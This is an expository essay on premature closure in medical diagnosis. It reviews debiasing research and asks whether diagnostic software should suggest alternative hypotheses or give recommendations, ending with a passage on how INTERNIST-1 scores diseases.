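# Designing AI to widen human hypotheses without replacing human judgment

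## Premature closure and two ways a machine can respond to it

When diagnosing a patient, a doctor usually keeps a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the patient's complaints, examination and test results. The doctor then gathers evidence until one condition stands out. Sometimes the doctor accepts one condition early and cuts short the search for others, which researchers call premature closure. Anyone who has to explain a case from partial evidence can make this mistake, including a mechanic with a dead engine, but researchers have studied it best in medical diagnosis.

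A computer can help by giving the doctor an answer, or by suggesting possibilities the doctor has not considered and leaving the choice open. The difference also matters outside medicine, because many proposals for using AI safely rely on a person to review the machine's output and reject it when necessary, and someone who has stopped thinking about the case is poorly placed to do that.

### A lawyer with abdominal pain

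In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave medical students a set of vignettes, or written cases. One describes a 45-year-old lawyer with persistent pain in the upper abdomen. He blames stress, since his clients are leaving and he went through a divorce two years ago. He had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago and hasn't been checked recently for its return. He has had an ulcer, is impotent, smokes forty cigarettes a day and has drunk a lot. On examination he has spider nevi (small web-like clusters of blood vessels) on his chest, a somewhat swollen abdomen, a liver with an irregular surface, fluid in the ankles and shrunken testicles. His liver enzymes and bilirubin are high.

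The lawyer has liver cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver often caused by heavy drinking. The prostate cancer is what Al Essa and colleagues call a salient distracting finding, a conspicuous fact that points to some other disease.

A reader could easily think at once that the cancer has come back. That is a first hypothesis, an explanation that a person forms before seeing any suggestion from an aid. The reader can then use it to explain much of the rest of the case, attributing the irregular liver to metastases and the impotence to surgery. The spider nevi fit badly, but only a reader who is still looking for problems with the hypothesis will be bothered by that.

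### Where first hypotheses come from

In the early 1970s, two groups, at Michigan State University and McMaster University, began observing clinicians at work. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) describes their methods. Experienced doctors and students saw standardized patients, people who present the same case in the same way each time. Participants at Michigan State thought aloud during the encounter, while those at McMaster watched a videotape of it afterwards and recalled what they had been thinking. Both groups of researchers found that within a few minutes the clinician had several diagnoses in mind and was collecting facts to rule them in or out. The Michigan State studies were reported in *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978), which became a classic of the field.

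Early hypotheses guide the doctor's search for evidence. Elstein and Schwarz (2002) explain in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* that each hypothesis predicts further findings that should be present if it is true, and the doctor looks for them. A doctor who suspects that the lawyer's cancer has returned will ask about weight loss and bone pain, while one who suspects a liver problem will ask how much he drinks, so the two will end up with different evidence about the same man.

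Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982), in *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, found the same habit in ordinary practice. They studied 62 encounters between simulated patients and randomly selected doctors (18 family physicians and 19 general internists). The doctors formed several hypotheses early and used them to guide their questions, rather than completing a routine inquiry before considering diagnoses.

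Forming hypotheses early is not a fault in itself. Both students and experts did it, and Norman reports that the experts' hypotheses were better, though the experts produced no more of them and were no quicker. The accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final conclusion. Early ideas are often right. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) examined 119 primary care visits and found that the patient's chief complaint was enough to produce the correct hypothesis in 78% of them.

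So a rule against early hypotheses would throw away a lot of good guesses, and there is some reason to doubt that it would help. Sprafka (1973), in *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, had thirty medical students work through three written problems. Some were told to form hypotheses early, some were told to withhold judgment until the end, and some were told neither. The instructions made no difference to the accuracy of their solutions.

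Elstein and Schwarz point out that in many complex problems the correct solution is not among the initial hypotheses, and a doctor who has become psychologically committed to one of them finds it harder to rethink the case. They also describe anchoring, which means staying too close to an early piece of information or an early judgment. The doctor revises their opinion as evidence arrives, but typically not enough.

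Anchoring and premature closure often occur together, but they are different failures. Anchoring means revising an opinion too little, while premature closure means ending the search too soon. A doctor could order every available test for the lawyer and still read each result as a sign of cancer. Sprafka relays a similar case from the Michigan State research, in which a physician hypothesized that a patient was hysterical rather than physically ill. The physician then asked fairly routine questions and got answers that contradicted the hypothesis, but never used them to evaluate it.

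### Premature closure in real errors

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined one hundred diagnostic errors collected from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed each case's records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors to find out what had contributed to the error. Errors of thinking contributed to 74% of the cases, and organizational problems, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65%, so the two often overlapped. Most of the errors of thinking occurred in putting the facts together. The most common cause was premature closure, which the paper defined as a failure to go on considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis.

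This finding made premature closure a target, but it needs careful interpretation. The reviewers knew that each diagnosis had been wrong, and they had to infer afterwards what the doctor had stopped considering. They also reviewed only errors, which left out doctors who stopped just as early and were right. The finding can therefore show that premature closure is common among mistakes, but not how risky it is to stop early.

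A more recent review, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, started from ordinary admissions instead of known errors. It covers 347 patients whom five Swiss hospitals admitted to internal medicine in 2022. Two clinicians read each record and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 patients, or 15%. In 40 of those cases, a failure to consider the correct diagnosis had contributed. This category is wider than premature closure, since a doctor can search for a long time and still not think of the right disease. The figure of 40 is perhaps more useful to anyone designing an aid, because a machine can supply a missing hypothesis.

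Experience only partly protects physicians from diagnostic error. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020), experienced physicians make better quick judgments but are also more likely to commit to a diagnosis early, which exposes them to premature closure and to overconfidence in a wrong answer.

### Measuring closure as it happens

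Al Essa and colleagues wanted to observe premature closure directly instead of inferring it from a chart. They began with two competing explanations of how a distracting finding harms a student's diagnosis. The student may accept the distracting idea and pay less attention to the rest of the case, which should speed up reading. Alternatively, reading should slow down if the distracting idea competes with the right one and the student needs longer to choose between them.

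Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates diagnosed twelve vignettes, which two internists had prepared from real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Each vignette had three versions: without the distracting finding, with it at the beginning, and with it at the end. Every student read four vignettes in each version and never saw the same patient twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory tests appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded the time spent on each. The researchers divided this time by the number of words because the texts differed in length.

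Two judges scored each diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0). In the lawyer's case, "cirrhosis" scored 1 and "liver abnormality" scored 0.5. The judges also counted the wrong answers that matched the distracting finding, in his case "recurrent prostate cancer".

| Version of the vignette | Mean accuracy | Mistakes matching the distracting finding | Reading time, seconds per word |
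|---|---|---|---|
| No distracting finding | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| Distracting finding at the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| Distracting finding at the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

The distracting finding lowered accuracy wherever it appeared. Mistakes that matched the finding more than doubled, so the students were drawn to the answer it suggested rather than just generally confused. Reading time fell significantly only when the finding came at the beginning. The saving was small, roughly nine seconds out of eighty-three on a text as long as the lawyer's, about 170 words. But faster reading is what we would expect from premature closure, and it counts against the idea of a prolonged competition between hypotheses.

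The physical examination results are the most convincing because the wording of that section should be the same in every version. A history with an extra sentence about cancer might be quicker to read per word for other reasons. Students who had already seen the distracting finding read the physical examination at 0.410 seconds per word, compared with 0.486 for students who had not. The differences for the laboratory tests were not significant.

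The gap between 0.11 and 0.17 is not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that an early distraction hurts accuracy more than a late one. Elstein and Schwarz even report that people give more weight to information that comes later in a case. Students who met the distracting finding last also made nearly as many matching mistakes as those who met it first, without reading significantly faster. Closing early therefore cannot be the only way a distracting detail leads to a wrong diagnosis.

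Another reason for caution is that the participants were students, who did badly even without a distraction. Earlier studies of residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, found similar patterns of accuracy and mistakes, but the comparison does not cover reading time. The instructions also told the students to imagine a busy emergency room, work as fast as possible, and bear in mind that the first impression is often correct. This comes close to asking for premature closure, and Al Essa and colleagues concede that the instructions may have amplified the effect.

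They also concede that confirmation bias could produce the same reading times. A student with this bias keeps reading, but mainly to verify the first hypothesis. The distinction matters in practice because someone who has stopped looking needs a reason to start again, while someone who is looking for support may take any new information as support. Researchers also disagree about whether bias or missing knowledge is the root of such errors, and Al Essa and colleagues lean towards missing knowledge.

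### A recommendation or a set of alternatives

Suppose now that a doctor has read the lawyer's history, is leaning towards a return of the cancer, and has a computer to hand.

A recommending aid offers one answer, such as "liver cirrhosis", perhaps with a probability, for the user to accept or reject. An alternative-suggesting aid offers further hypotheses, or evidence about them, and leaves the choice to the user. It might list cirrhosis, stomach cancer and a new ulcer alongside the doctor's own idea, or display a note that prostate cancer does not account for spider nevi.

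The recommending aid's one-line answer is quick to read, and if the program is right more often than the doctor, a doctor who always accepted its answer would make fewer mistakes. In this example the lawyer gets the right diagnosis. But the program will be wrong in some cases, and it may make the same mistake as the doctor. If the screen shows "recurrent prostate cancer", the doctor has even less reason to look at the lawyer's chest, and will stop searching as early as before but with more confidence in the first hypothesis.

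The aid that suggests alternatives directly addresses the failure found in 40 of the 52 Swiss cases. It also fits Norman's report that experts differ from novices in the quality of their hypotheses, not in their general method. Timing may also matter, since *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* cites evidence that family physicians may miss cancers they do not consider early on.

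Still, someone who is shown a hypothesis may not test it. Sprafka found that the students who scored poorly on the one problem with a complex solution had thought of the elements of that solution and then dropped them. Each extra hypothesis may also lead to another test, and most patients in primary care should not have to undergo invasive or expensive investigations just in case.

A wrong suggestion might also mislead the doctor, as the prostate cancer misled the students, because a suggestion on a screen is conspicuous. Al Essa and colleagues did not test this. But in their experiment a misleading detail at the very end of a case was enough to mislead people, and an aid that makes suggestions after the doctor has seen everything would add them at the same point.

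The line between the two aids is not always sharp. A list with cirrhosis at the top and "90%" beside it is effectively a recommendation. How the doctor uses the list also matters, since a doctor who always takes the top item is treating it as a recommendation.

Deference means adopting the machine's answer in a particular case without a check that could have led to rejecting it, even if the answer happens to be correct. Automation bias is a disposition, visible over many cases, to accept automated output too readily, including when it is wrong. Neither is limited to foolish users. Hartigan and colleagues note that physicians who are reasoning slowly and deliberately may override their own sound judgment and defer to a senior colleague or an outside resource.

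An aid that suggests alternatives therefore has to meet two requirements. It has to reduce premature closure, so that people take more hypotheses seriously and give up a wrong first idea more often. It also has to leave people judging for themselves, rather than merely picking from what the machine has supplied.

Measuring accuracy alone will not answer both questions. Suppose two doctors see "liver cirrhosis" on the screen and write it down. The first goes back to the examination before writing it, and would have dropped the idea if the liver had been smooth and the chest clear. The second copies it. Both doctors get the same score, and the lawyer gets the same treatment either way. But if the screen had shown "gallstones" instead, only the first doctor would have had much chance of noticing the liver.

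## Does asking people for alternatives work without a machine?

The simplest aid is an instruction to stop before settling on a diagnosis and think of reasons it may be wrong, or of other explanations for the case. A teacher can give it in a lecture, and a hospital can print it on a card. If it works well, software that suggests alternatives has little to add, so it makes sense to look at this evidence before building any.

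Researchers call such procedures debiasing, their term for any attempt to reduce a systematic error in judgment. Most of the encouraging results come from psychology experiments, and most of the disappointing ones come from medicine.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases all arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about a social issue and one on how people test their impression of someone's personality. They prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more conspicuous. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite corrected people's judgments more than the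 appeal to fairness did. Trying to be fair was apparently not enough, and people did better when they had something specific to think about.

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested the method on anchoring in numerical estimates, with participants who knew the subject. Earlier researchers had offered prizes for accuracy and warned people about the effect, but neither reduced it.

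An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers, one at a time, and asked whether a dent was still worth fixing. He told half of them that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and the other half about 5,000. He then asked whether that price was too high or too low, and what the car was really worth. Before the last question, he told half the experts that a friend had called the price too high (or too low), and asked them for arguments against that price.

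Experts who gave no counterarguments valued the car at 3,563 marks after hearing the high price and 2,520 after hearing the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. Among experts who gave counterarguments, the gap was 347 marks. The gap fell from about 1.6 standard deviations to about 0.5, which is a large effect for one extra question.

Mussweiler and colleagues explain this by which facts come to mind. Someone who asks whether a car could be worth 5,000 marks thinks of facts that fit that price, and can then use those facts most easily in the estimate. Looking for counterarguments brings up other facts. But the expert could also tell from the question about the friend whether the price was supposed to be too high or too low, and a doctor with a mistaken first hypothesis gets no such hint.

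Their second experiment also gives reason for care. They showed 31 students a figure of 20% or 80%, which they said was random, and then asked how likely Chancellor Kohl was to win the next German election and how likely the opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine was to be nominated. Before answering, students listed three arguments for the event, three against it, or none. Arguments for the event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever figure the students had seen. Students who had seen 80% and then argued for the event gave even higher estimates.

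Listing arguments therefore shifts a judgment in the direction they support, which corrects an error only if the error lies in the opposite direction. Mussweiler and colleagues concede that using the method to counter an influence that isn't there can make an accurate judgment worse. This matters in medicine, where the first hypothesis is often right.

### Explaining more than one outcome

The opposite of "the price is too high" is "the price is too low", but "the cancer has come back" has no single opposite. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, asked whether considering any plausible alternative would reduce bias, even if it wasn't the opposite.

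In the experiment, 307 students read the case histories of two firefighters, one successful and one not, and their answers to a risk-taking test. The answers showed no relationship between taking risks and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why risk-taking might not matter. Others explained one of these relationships and then a second. A control group did math problems instead. Everyone then rated how they believed risk-taking was related to success, from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship.

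Explaining a single relationship made students believe in it. Those who explained the positive one gave an average rating of 10.12, those who explained the negative one gave 5.87, and the control group gave 8.24. All six groups that explained two relationships averaged between 8.24 and 8.93, with no significant difference from the control group. It made no difference whether the second relationship was the opposite of the first or "no relationship". The students who explained two relationships were as confident in their ratings as everyone else, so they were not simply confused.

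The students' written reasons are more interesting for a designer because they show what the students were considering. Students who had explained two relationships mentioned 1.58 relationships on average, against 1.29 for those who had explained one, and the two groups were equally likely to mention a relationship they had not been asked about. The control group mentioned 1.55, so the second explanation undid the narrowing caused by the first but did not lead students to consider more relationships than they would have on their own. Undoing that narrowing would still help a doctor who has already fixed on a hypothesis.

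In a second experiment, 548 students read about two football teams, Norwood and Medway, and explained how one of them might win. Explaining a convincing Medway win made students favor Medway. Students who then explained a narrow Medway win lost most of this bias, even though the facts they remembered still favored Medway. Imagining a different way the game could go, even with the same winner, seems to have been enough to weaken the effect of the first explanation. A third experiment found that the benefit depended on how plausible people found the alternative. In diagnosis, how plausible an alternative seems depends on what the doctor knows about the disease.

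### When the search backfires

Asking people for more alternatives can help less than asking for a few. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found this in *When Debiasing Backfires*, a study of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it. Their students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read no outcome, while others read that one side or the other had won. The researchers then asked some of the students who had read an outcome to list two thoughts about how the war might have gone the other way, and others to list ten.

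| What the students did | Probability of the reported outcome, first experiment | Probability of the reported outcome, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Read no outcome (either side's chance of winning) | 45% | 48% |
| Read an outcome, listed nothing | not included | 58% |
| Read an outcome, listed two thoughts | 55% | 54% |
| Read an outcome, listed ten thoughts | 76% | 68% |

Students in the ten-thought groups produced about seven thoughts on average in the first experiment and nine in the second. They came up with more counterarguments than anyone else but were the most convinced that the outcome had been likely. Sanna and colleagues' explanation is that the students found it hard to produce ten thoughts and apparently concluded that there were few ways the war could have turned out differently. The more difficult students rated the task, the more probable they judged the reported outcome.

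Asking people for two thoughts did no harm, but in the second experiment it did not significantly reduce the bias either.

In a follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz (2003) asked people for either four or twelve thoughts about how a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have ended differently. Asking for twelve again increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was in the opposite direction.

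All these students were judging an outcome reported to them, rather than defending their own diagnosis, but the same thing could happen in a clinic. A doctor who suspects that the lawyer's cancer has returned might try to think of ten other explanations, get stuck after three, and feel surer about the cancer. Yet there may be other explanations that the doctor doesn't know about. A list supplied by someone else would spare the doctor the difficulty of thinking of them, though these experiments did not test one.

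### Structured reflection

The best-known version of the method for doctors is structured reflection. The doctor gives a quick diagnosis, then goes back through the case and notes which findings support it, which count against it, and which expected findings are missing. The doctor then names alternatives and checks each one the same way. In the lawyer's case, the doctor would have to list the spider nevi as evidence against prostate cancer.

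*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede et al., 2010) tested reflection on 36 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases looked like an earlier case but had a different cause. The resemblance was meant to produce availability bias, the tendency to overrate a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. Finally, the residents diagnosed those four lookalike cases again by reflection.

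The second-year residents showed the bias. They scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalike cases and 2.19 on the others, and reflection raised their lookalike score to 2.03. The first-year residents did not show the bias. They did better on the lookalikes than on the other cases, but reflection still raised their lookalike score from 2.03 to 2.31.

These gains, of about half a point and a quarter of a point, are useful. However, reflection always came second and on the same cases, so part of the benefit may come from a second look. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes an editorial by Steven Pauker and John Wong, who object that the study ignored the time reflection takes and argue that reflection must be "applied selectively to be practical". Selective use is difficult because the doctors who most need to reflect are those who see no reason to.

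Hartigan and colleagues suggest that reflection may also require adequate background knowledge. They describe another experiment by Mamede's group in which conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but medical students less accurate. Merely slowing down does not seem to help much. In one study Hartigan and colleagues cite, residents told to slow down spent longer on their cases but were no more accurate.

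### Training people to catch themselves

Cognitive forcing strategies are rules that doctors learn to apply to their own thinking, such as looking for a second fracture after finding the first. (Software designers use a similar term for programs that make users think before showing them advice.) The hope is that doctors who know the common mistakes will notice when they might be making one and search again.

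Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested this with 191 senior medical students on a four-week emergency medicine rotation. A group of 145 students attended a 90-minute seminar on two biases, with practice cases and feedback, while the other 46 had that time for private study. One of the biases was search satisficing, a form of premature closure in which the doctor finds one problem and misses a second. The exam at the end of the rotation included two cases with a second diagnosis to find, two with only one diagnosis, and two with an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one.

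The training made no significant difference. When there was a second diagnosis, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for it. Only 45% of each group found the uncommon diagnoses. When there was no second diagnosis, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others still reported one. Many of these students were willing to keep searching but could not tell when there was a second diagnosis to find.

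The trial has weaknesses. Sherbino and colleagues did not randomize the students, and they tested them more than three weeks after the seminar. With this many students, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, moved the prompt closer to the decision. They randomly assigned doctors and students to work through ten online cases with or without SLOW, a checklist that users had to complete after each case before continuing. Its letters stood for asking whether you are sure, looking for what is lacking, and considering the opposite and the worst case.

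Those who used the tool got 2.8 cases right on average, and those who didn't got 3.1. The confidence interval runs from almost one case worse to about half a case better, so a large benefit looks unlikely among people who finished. But only 76 of the 300 recruits gave usable answers, when the plan called for about 168. Users of the tool also didn't take significantly longer than the others, so they may have just clicked through it.

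O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 doctors and students, who talked through the cases as they worked on them. They liked the tool. They rarely changed an answer, though changes were a little more common with SLOW, and some who kept a wrong diagnosis made safer plans for the patient. A count of correct diagnoses would miss that benefit. But the contrast between the interviews and the trial is a reason not to judge any aid by how thoughtful it makes people feel.

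### Two kinds of checklist

In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) distinguish two kinds of checklist, both of which fit on a card. A general checklist gives advice about thinking, such as to pause and reflect. A differential diagnosis checklist names diseases that can cause the patient's complaint, so unlike the general one, it can suggest a disease the doctor hasn't thought of.

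Shimizu and colleagues (2013) compared the two kinds of checklist. Their 188 medical students read five cases and immediately wrote down the three most likely diagnoses, then revised them with each checklist in turn. Half of the students started with the general one. An overview of checklist studies by AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports a significant benefit from the list of diseases in this comparison. For another content-specific checklist, the overview reports an accuracy of 50.1% with the list and 41.9% without.

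*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and Hautz, 2021) offers a more direct comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 90 advanced medical students to four groups, each of which worked on six computer-based patients. One group had to write down every diagnosis they considered, with no other help. Two groups had the same prompt and a list of possible diagnoses, which contained the correct one in only half the cases. The last group just gave a final diagnosis. The list improved accuracy only when it included the correct diagnosis, so its content helped more than the act of writing down alternatives.

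Checklists have drawbacks too. *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration* found some benefit from a checklist in the first half of a test and none in the second, and concluded that the time and effort of using it had offset the gain.

### Why the reviews disagree

Recent summaries of this research range from cautiously favorable to negative. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, calls the evidence mixed but says it tends to favor training, citing a 2023 scoping review. Hartigan and colleagues find no strong evidence that drawing doctors' attention to error-prone situations reduces their errors. Norman and colleagues (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, call teaching doctors to recognize biases ineffective. They say that strategies that reorganize doctors' knowledge have small but consistent benefits.

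Much of the difference probably comes from what the studies measure. Ginsburg gave 14 first-year residents a half-hour lecture on biases. The number who rated their knowledge of biases as good or extensive rose from five to twelve, and all 14 said they were likely to change how they practiced. None of this shows that they made fewer mistakes. A review that counts such results as successes will find more of them than one that counts only improvements in diagnosis.

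Outside medicine, there is some evidence that debiasing training can carry over to later decisions. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that training with games improved decisions on a later case, apparently because people tested hypotheses in a less one-sided way. The games gave players personal feedback and practice across several kinds of problem, much more than a lecture or a card offers.

### Competing hypotheses in intelligence work

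Intelligence analysts also have to explain situations from partial evidence, and they have a more elaborate procedure for it. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described the analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. An item that fits every hypothesis doesn't help the analyst choose, so the analyst looks for items that fit some and not others. The analyst then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it over the one with the most in its favor.

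In a grid for the lawyer, pain in the upper abdomen would fit nearly every diagnosis. The spider nevi would fit cirrhosis far better than a return of prostate cancer, and a doctor who filled in that row honestly would have trouble ignoring the difference.

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method meant to prevent premature closure, has done poorly in experiments. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) tested it on professionals, half of whom had experience in intelligence. It significantly reduced bias only among those without that experience. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it left out some steps, showed no clear reduction in confirmation bias, and may have become less consistent and less accurate.

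A grid makes people write down how the evidence bears on each hypothesis, but they still have to supply the hypotheses and know what evidence each one predicts. The card that tells a doctor to think again has the same limit.

### Bias or missing knowledge

A dispute about why people get diagnoses wrong underlies these results. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician who has catalogued 32 biases that can affect diagnosis, represents one side. On this view, doctors often go wrong because they rely on quick, intuitive judgments and neglect evidence that should have changed their minds. The proposed remedy is to teach them to watch their own thinking and override it when necessary. Ginsburg agrees, writing that medical errors come largely from faulty thinking "rather than lack of knowledge".

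Geoff Norman, Henk Schmidt and Sílvia Mamede, who have all worked on several of these experiments, put more weight on knowledge. A doctor who doesn't know which findings distinguish two similar diseases will confuse them, however careful the reflection. Norman and colleagues accept that experimenters can induce biases, but say nobody has established how much these biases contribute to real diagnostic errors.

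The most useful evidence that knowledge can protect against bias is Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria's *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020). The researchers randomly assigned 91 internal medicine residents in Brazil to compare and contrast the possible diagnoses for either chronic diarrhea or jaundice. They later exposed the residents to a case of one disease, then gave them a similar-looking case of another. Residents who had not studied that group of diseases were twice as likely to wrongly repeat the earlier diagnosis. The training taught residents about the diseases but did not teach them how to reason.

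This result makes the two explanations less opposed than they sound. A recent case misled the residents without the training, which is a bias in the ordinary sense, but how much it misled them depended on what they knew.

In August 2026 Norman renewed the argument in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues in which a distracting finding led students astray. Norman objects that the finding had no special status for the students. It was one more fact about the patient, and changing the probability of a diagnosis in response to a fact is what a rational doctor should do. A program that applied Bayes' rule would do the same. In its simplest form, the rule is

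odds of A over B after a finding = odds before it × (how often the finding occurs with A ÷ how often it occurs with B).

The lawyer's history supports Norman's point. A cancer can recur only in someone who has already had it, so learning about the earlier cancer has to make "recurrent prostate cancer" more probable. Norman reports using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of this case and says the results support the argument.

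But Bayes' rule also applies to the remaining findings. The irregular liver, the spider nevi and the shrunken testicles should raise the odds of cirrhosis again, and whether the students went wrong depends on whether they gave those findings enough weight. Showing that the cancer should count does not establish how much. Bayes' rule also does not explain why students who saw the distracting finding first then read the physical examination faster. Norman acknowledges that the calculation predicts the same results whether the distraction comes early or late, and regards the observed difference in results as small.

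Norman's broader objection is harder to answer. Reviewers who look for biases in the same case disagree about which ones are present, and there is little evidence that teaching people to recognize biases reduces diagnostic errors. If experts cannot reliably identify a bias in someone else's written case, a busy doctor is unlikely to catch it in their own thinking.

O'Sullivan and Schofield designed their cases to need no advanced knowledge, yet people still got most of them wrong. This suggests that lack of knowledge does not fully explain the errors, which leaves room for bias as a cause. But their tool did not improve the answers, so the study does not support prompting people for alternatives.

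### What a prompt cannot supply

Prompts may work mainly by bringing out what people already know, which would explain fairly well why they succeeded in the laboratory and failed in medicine. The mechanics had years of experience with cars, and anyone can imagine a different winner of a football game. But a fourth-year medical student who has never learned that shrunken testicles in a man with a swollen abdomen suggest cirrhosis may get no closer to that diagnosis by thinking again.

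This gives a designer a reason to build a tool that shows doctors specific diagnoses. If a doctor knows about cirrhosis but hasn't thought of it, seeing the word may be enough. If the doctor knows too little about it, they can at least look it up, which they couldn't do if told only to "consider alternatives." If the doctor has the right hypothesis in mind but is neglecting it, a prompt to compare the evidence might work nearly as well as software and would be much cheaper.

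But a name alone does not tell the doctor how to recognize the disease. The residents in Brazil improved after learning what separates one disease from another, which a bare list does not include. An unsure student who sees "cirrhosis" beside "recurrent prostate cancer" may still choose the cancer.

Reading about a disease can also make doctors less accurate. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases and diagnosed a set of cases six hours later. Their average accuracy was 0.56 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about but were something else, against 0.70 on cases that resembled the other disease. They did worse because the disease they had read about came to mind too easily. An aid that displays several diseases does not single one out, but it still makes some easier to think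 of than others.

The printed list is the same for everyone with abdominal pain, whether or not they have spider nevi, so it has to be either long or incomplete. The students in Kämmer's experiment gained nothing from a list that lacked the right answer. A program that uses the patient's own findings could offer a shorter list that is more likely to include the disease.

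## What diagnosis-suggesting software has done for doctors' accuracy

Jack Myers, who chaired the department of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh until 1970, believed that busy doctors often missed diagnoses they knew about because they didn't consider them, and that internal medicine had become too large for one person to know. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, he recalls wondering whether a computer could help with both problems.

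Researchers have since judged such programs in two ways, by measuring how often the program's list contains the right diagnosis and by measuring how much more often doctors reach it after using the program. The first figure can be very high even when the second is small, so it matters which one a claim about "accuracy" refers to.

### How the older programs rank diseases

Myers built his program, INTERNIST-1, with the computer scientist Harry Pople and with Randolph Miller, who joined as a medical student. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) explains how it works. The program stores profiles of more than 500 diseases, each listing the findings that occur in patients with that disease. Each finding in a profile has an evoking strength, from 0 to 5, for how strongly it suggests the disease, and a frequency,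 from 1 to 5, for how often patients with the disease have it. Each finding also has an import, from 1 to 5, which measures how badly it needs an explanation and is the same for every disease. Myers gives loss of appetite as an example of import 1 and a massively enlarged spleen as an example of import 5.

The doctor enters which findings are present and which are absent. The program then collects every disease that could explain at least one of the findings present, and scores each of them:

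score = points for findings the disease explains − points for expected findings that are absent − points for findings the disease leaves unexplained

The points rise faster than the numbers they come from, so one very specific finding can outweigh several vague ones.

| Number | Evoking strength (points added) | Frequency (points lost if the finding is absent) | Import (points lost if the finding is unexplained) |
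|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | not used | not used |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

Miller and colleagues print the whole profile for alcoholic hepatitis, liver inflammation that is caused by drinking and can precede cirrhosis. The profile is enough to work out part of a score for the lawyer with abdominal pain. The entries below include two assumptions, that he has no fever and that shrunken testicles have an import of 3.

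| Entry for the lawyer | Number used | Points for alcoholic hepatitis |
|---|---|---|
| Male | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Aged 26 to 55 | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Pain in the upper abdomen | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Swollen ankles | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| History of chronic alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Spider nevi | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| No fever | Frequency 4 | −15 |
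| Shrunken testicles (not in the profile) | Import 3 | −10 |
| Total | | 5 |

The program uses only the differences between diseases' scores, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. It compares the leading disease with its competitors, which are diseases that explain much the same findings. The program doesn't count two diseases as competitors if together they explain more than either does alone, because the patient might have both. When the leading disease is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program diagnoses it.

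When the lead is smaller, the program prompts the user for more findings. If the leading disease is 46 to 89 points ahead, the questions are meant to confirm it. If two to four diseases are within 45 points of the top, the questions are meant to separate them, and if five or more are, the questions are meant to rule some out. Once the program has concluded that the patient has one disease, it adds points to related ones. If it concluded that the lawyer had alcoholic hepatitis, for instance, cirrhosis would gain 60 points.

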